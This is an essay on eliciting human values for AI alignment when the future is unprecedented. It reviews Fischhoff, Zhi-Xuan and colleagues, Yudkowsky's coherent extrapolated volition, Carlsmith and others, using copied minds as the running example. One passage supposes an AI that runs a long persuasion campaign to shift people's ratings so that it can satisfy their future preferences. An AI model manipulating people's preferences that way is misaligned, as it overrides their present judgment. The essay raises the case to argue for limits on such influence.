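The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper on eliciting values, subtitled "Is there anything in there?", describes a range of possible answers. At one end, people have articulated values and already know what they want on almost any subject. At the other, they have only basic values and must work out a view on anything unfamiliar when asked. According to *Measuring Labile Values*, researchers typically take the first view, assuming that people's values are developed enough to elicit in whatever form suits the researcher.

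The best evidence for Fischhoff's doubts is that wording matters less to people who have already thought about a question. In the extinction surveys, the utopian description changed many of the public's answers but hardly any from people committed to reducing existential risk. If the public had firm views that the original question measured badly, that question would probably have measured the committed group's views badly too.

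Kanwal and Tran describe formal models that take the idea further, using mathematics from quantum physics. In these models, a person's preference has no definite value until someone asks about it. In a simple version, an arrow represents the person's state of mind, and each question has "yes" and "no" directions at right angles to each other. The chance of a yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" direction. Answering then turns the arrow to the direction of the answer given.

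Suppose someone's arrow points at 0°, the "yes" direction for allowing copying is at 30°, and the "yes" direction for letting a copy inherit half the family home is at 60°. If the survey asks about copying first, the chance of a yes is:

cos² 30° = 0.75

If it asks about the home first, the person says yes with a probability of cos² 60° = 0.25, which leaves them 30° from a yes to copying, and no with a probability of 0.75, which leaves them 60° from it. The chance that they then approve copying is:

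0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

Asking about the home first halves support for copying, and neither order gives a truer figure. The angles are invented, and a more ordinary explanation for such an effect is that the question about the home reminds people of their children.

The main objection is that people can lack a ready answer even though their values determine one. Few people know what 17 × 24 is, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. People might construct their views on copying in the same way, starting from values they have held for decades. Fischhoff's position is compatible with this, because he thinks people infer their views from basic values. If separate groups given opposing but fair briefings reached the same conclusion, that would be evidence against the stronger claim that there is nothing to find.

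Someone could accept the stronger claim and still use surveys. Fischhoff (2005) set out psychologists' alternatives to the usual valuation surveys, which suggests he thought better surveys were possible. But an AI that accepted the claim would have to treat its questions as actions with consequences, as MacLean wanted doctors to do with their explanations.

### Preferences as clues to values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, even if researchers could measure them perfectly. They think people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values but may leave out much of it. The answer "I'd vote against copying" could express a religious belief, worry about a daughter's inheritance or distrust of the companies involved, and an AI would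 need to respond differently to each.

They also show why an AI can't work backward from choices to values. AI researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a yes-or-no question, the standard formula is:

chance of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more the person values yes than no, and β is how reliably they choose what they value more. If someone says yes 60% of the time, then β × d is about 0.4. They might have a weak preference that they follow fairly reliably (d = 0.4, β = 1) or a strong one that they follow unreliably (d = 4, β = 0.1). They might even value no more and tend to choose what they value less (d = −0.4, β = −1). All three people would say yes equally often, so repeating the question any number of times couldn't distinguish them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring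 simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd third one.

People do not always have an exchange rate between their values. Someone may be unable to say whether surviving death matters more to them than their family's security. An AI could mistake this for indifference, but if the person were indifferent, a small improvement to one side, such as a slightly larger inheritance for their children, would be enough for them to choose. If they still can't choose, they have no settled rate at which to trade one value for the other, and any rate the AI inferred would be its own invention.

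Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. An AI that advises people on copying would then be judged as an adviser, so it would explain both sides, admit what it didn't know and leave the decision to them, whatever they said they wanted to hear.

One objection is that people disagree about such standards too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgments should count. They answer that the standards should be ones that those affected agree on, but someone still has to ask people what they agree on. People are also familiar with the role of an adviser, while nobody has experience of an AI that carries out a forty-year plan for a whole society, so people would have to construct standards for it as well. The proposal would lose much of its appeal if judgments about norms proved as sensitive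 to wording as preferences are, and the framing effects on moral judgments suggest that at least some of them are. But most of those judgments concerned particular cases, and people might be steadier about general rules such as "an adviser should not lie".

### Idealised preferences

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for wouldn't give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from humanity's volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

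On this account, a person's answer about copied minds is like Fred's request, and the AI's job is to work out how that answer would change. Yudkowsky expected the result to be messy and proposed three ways to measure how messy. Spread is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict themselves, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today.

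Yudkowsky thinks that the more spread, muddle and distance there is, the less the AI should push people toward a particular future. He also thinks a warning should need less support than an instruction. If our distant descendants had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely instead of guessing. Later in the essay, he questions building in the rules for weighing agreement, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor starting design.

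This account deals well with mistakes of fact, as in Fred's case, but philosophical disagreements are harder for it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, had been inclined to accept that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value, but he came to doubt that this could provide an authoritative standard. If a machine's goal were written in its code, its designers could give it more knowledge and check that the goal was still the same. People have no such record of their values. On this view, their values are whatever the process of idealisation produces, so nobody can check the process by asking whether it preserved them.

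He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it thinks it would corrupt her. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Someone has to decide whether her idealised self has read the book before saying what that self values. The order of experiences could also matter, since someone who read the novel before having children might have different values from someone who read it afterward.

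Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right process and finds problems with all of them:

- **Give the person all the facts.** Facts alone don't say how to weigh survival against family security. A being that could know everything would also be so unlike the person that they might have no reason to trust it.
- **Let the person choose the process.** People are often torn about how to make up their minds, just as they are about what to want. They could also choose badly, and under this rule nobody could say so.
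- **Let the idealised person choose.** This is circular, because someone has to idealise the person first. A person whom someone had brainwashed might sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, but thought they might all lead to much the same one. Carlsmith also thinks they might agree, and that the account still has some force if they don't. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks. An AI could therefore have good evidence that everyone would reject some futures on reflection, even if it didn't know which future they would choose.

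The account would be weaker if people who reflected for a long time by different routes reached very different conclusions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers that likely if there are no moral facts independent of what people care about. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters must still decide which experiences are best. The paper then considers whether trade and compromise between people with different values could substitute for agreement.

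### Asking only near questions

An AI could ask people whom they trust, what they want to keep reversible and how they would like to make the decision later, instead of asking them to judge the far future. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues have proposed a chain of such questions. A person says who is slightly better placed than they are to think about the problem, and that person does the same, so nobody has to judge a distant world from the present. The philosopher Toby Ord and others have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then take its time deciding what to do with the future. Similarly, the AI in Yudkowsky's plan would leave options open where humanity's course is not yet predictable.

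The case for this approach is that people have practice with near questions. Most people have trusted a friend with a secret or a mechanic with a car and found out how it went, which is feedback they can't get on questions about copied minds. Near questions also need shorter forecasts, since people may have to judge only the next stage of a plan. There is a little evidence that different methods agree on near questions, such as whether AI agents should ask permission before acting.

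Framing can also affect answers to near questions, such as who should decide. "Should a citizens' assembly decide in 2060 whether to allow copying?" and "Should five hundred strangers decide whether your grandchildren can survive death?" could describe the same proposal. A chain of trust, in which each decision-maker hands the question to the next, can also go wrong gradually. If each handover had a 1% chance of passing the question to the wrong person and nobody could later repair the mistake, a chain of 100 handovers would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding.

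Waiting also closes off some options. If a government bans copying for fifty years so that people can think, everyone who dies in the meantime loses the chance of being copied. If it allows copying during those years, it can't reverse the decision without killing the copies. The people who finally decide will also have grown up under one policy or the other. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, another essay in the same series as *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people can act this century in ways that predictably affect the far future. If so, some decisions can't be left to later generations.

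The approach depends on answers to near questions being steadier than answers to far ones. Researchers could easily test this by asking the same people near and far questions about copying, rewording both, and repeating them a month later. If answers about whom to trust changed as often as answers about copied minds, the main advantage of asking only near questions would be that each mistake would be smaller.

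### Rules for how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran note that AI systems already influence what people want. Their example is video recommendations, which can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. In their model, an AI's actions change both the world and the people who judge it, so satisfying today's preferences is an incomplete goal. They want designers to control how preferences change over time, and they set five conditions: people's values should stay coherent, people should endorse the changes on reflection, the changes should rest on good information, limits should protect people from manipulation, and people should keep their power to choose when the future is uncertain.

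An example shows why some such rule is needed. Suppose people now rate a ban on copying at 6 and legal copying at 2, but after a long campaign by an AI they would rate the ban at 3 and legal copying at 9. An AI that maximizes people's satisfaction at the time will run the campaign and allow copying, because 9 is more than 6. An AI that goes by their present views will leave the ban alone, because 6 is more than 2. So will an AI that may act only when both the present and the future person would approve.

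A strict version of that last rule would also prevent the AI from mentioning inheritance to someone who had thought only about survival, since this might change their mind. Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this problem to be general. They compared eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve people whose preferences can change, and each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful.

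Kanwal and Tran reply to the worry about interference by pointing out that societies already shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, public health campaigns discourage smoking, and medical ethics distinguishes a patient's free decision from one made under coercion or illness. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that preferences formed under inequality can't be taken at face value.

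Someone who can declare another person's preference distorted can overrule them, so it matters who sets the rules for judging preferences. Doctors have this power over some patients, but a court can check how they use it. A company that wrote the rules for its own AI would have a financial interest in the result, and a government might favor preferences that kept it in office. Letting the public write the rules would be fairer, but the AI systems those rules cover might have influenced what the public thinks about them.

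Some of the five conditions are also weaker than others when the subject is an unprecedented future. Arbitrary answers can be coherent, as the prices in the scream experiment were. A change may itself cause people to endorse it, which is the problem in Paul's vampire example. People have little good information about copied minds on which to base their views. Limiting manipulation and protecting people's power to choose are more useful conditions, because an outside inspector could check them without knowing which preferences are right.

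Evidence that AI had little lasting influence on people would make such rules less urgent. The persuasive effect of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly faded within ten months, but each person had only one short conversation, whereas many people now talk to AI systems every day.

### Where the accounts part

These six accounts overlap a great deal. Simonson accepts that context matters, Fischhoff accepts that people have basic values, and Yudkowsky would leave open the questions that humanity hasn't settled. They still disagree about two things, and more of the usual surveys would settle neither.

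One test of these accounts is whether independent ways of asking lead to the same answer on unfamiliar subjects. If Simonson is right, different methods should agree more as they improve. If people have no preference until someone asks, better methods will only make the different answers more precise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept that preferences differ between methods, as long as the reasons behind them don't. Yudkowsky's account requires agreement between ways of reflecting, and people who want to ask only near questions need agreement only on those.

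In laboratory studies, different methods mostly agreed only on easy comparisons, which counts against Simonson's view for questions as hard as copying minds. But no one has run a large test of several methods on an unprecedented future, so his view remains possible. Even if such a test found agreement, Kanwal and Tran would want to know whether the methods agreed because people value the same things or because the same films and language models had influenced everyone.

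The other disagreement is whether a changed preference can be better than the one it replaced. Everyone accepts that it can in some cases. Carlsmith describes a man who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that the puppy is a robot with no feelings. Telling him the truth would change what he wants, and few people would call that manipulation. Carlsmith also describes a woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and who loses money by trading tickets in a circle. She would be better off breaking the circle, though her preferences don't determine where to break it. The altruist who reads the egoist novel is neither misinformed nor inconsistent, and the accounts disagree about this case.

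One possible test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An AI could apply it by giving half of a group arguments for copying and the other half arguments against. If both halves moved 13 points in the direction the AI argued for, the AI's skill probably mattered more than the merits of copying. If one half moved 13 points and the other 2, the arguments probably made the difference. The test can mislead in both directions. People would have loved a different hometown if they had grown up there, but nobody thinks this makes their love a mistake. And a message might work only because of its content, as the novel does, and still seem to its future readers like a kind of brainwashing.

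Someone who believes that people already had their values before the conversation can call a change of mind a correction when it brings their answers closer to those values. If the conversation is instead thought to have produced the new view, one can say only that the person now wants something else, unless the change also removed an error of fact or logic.
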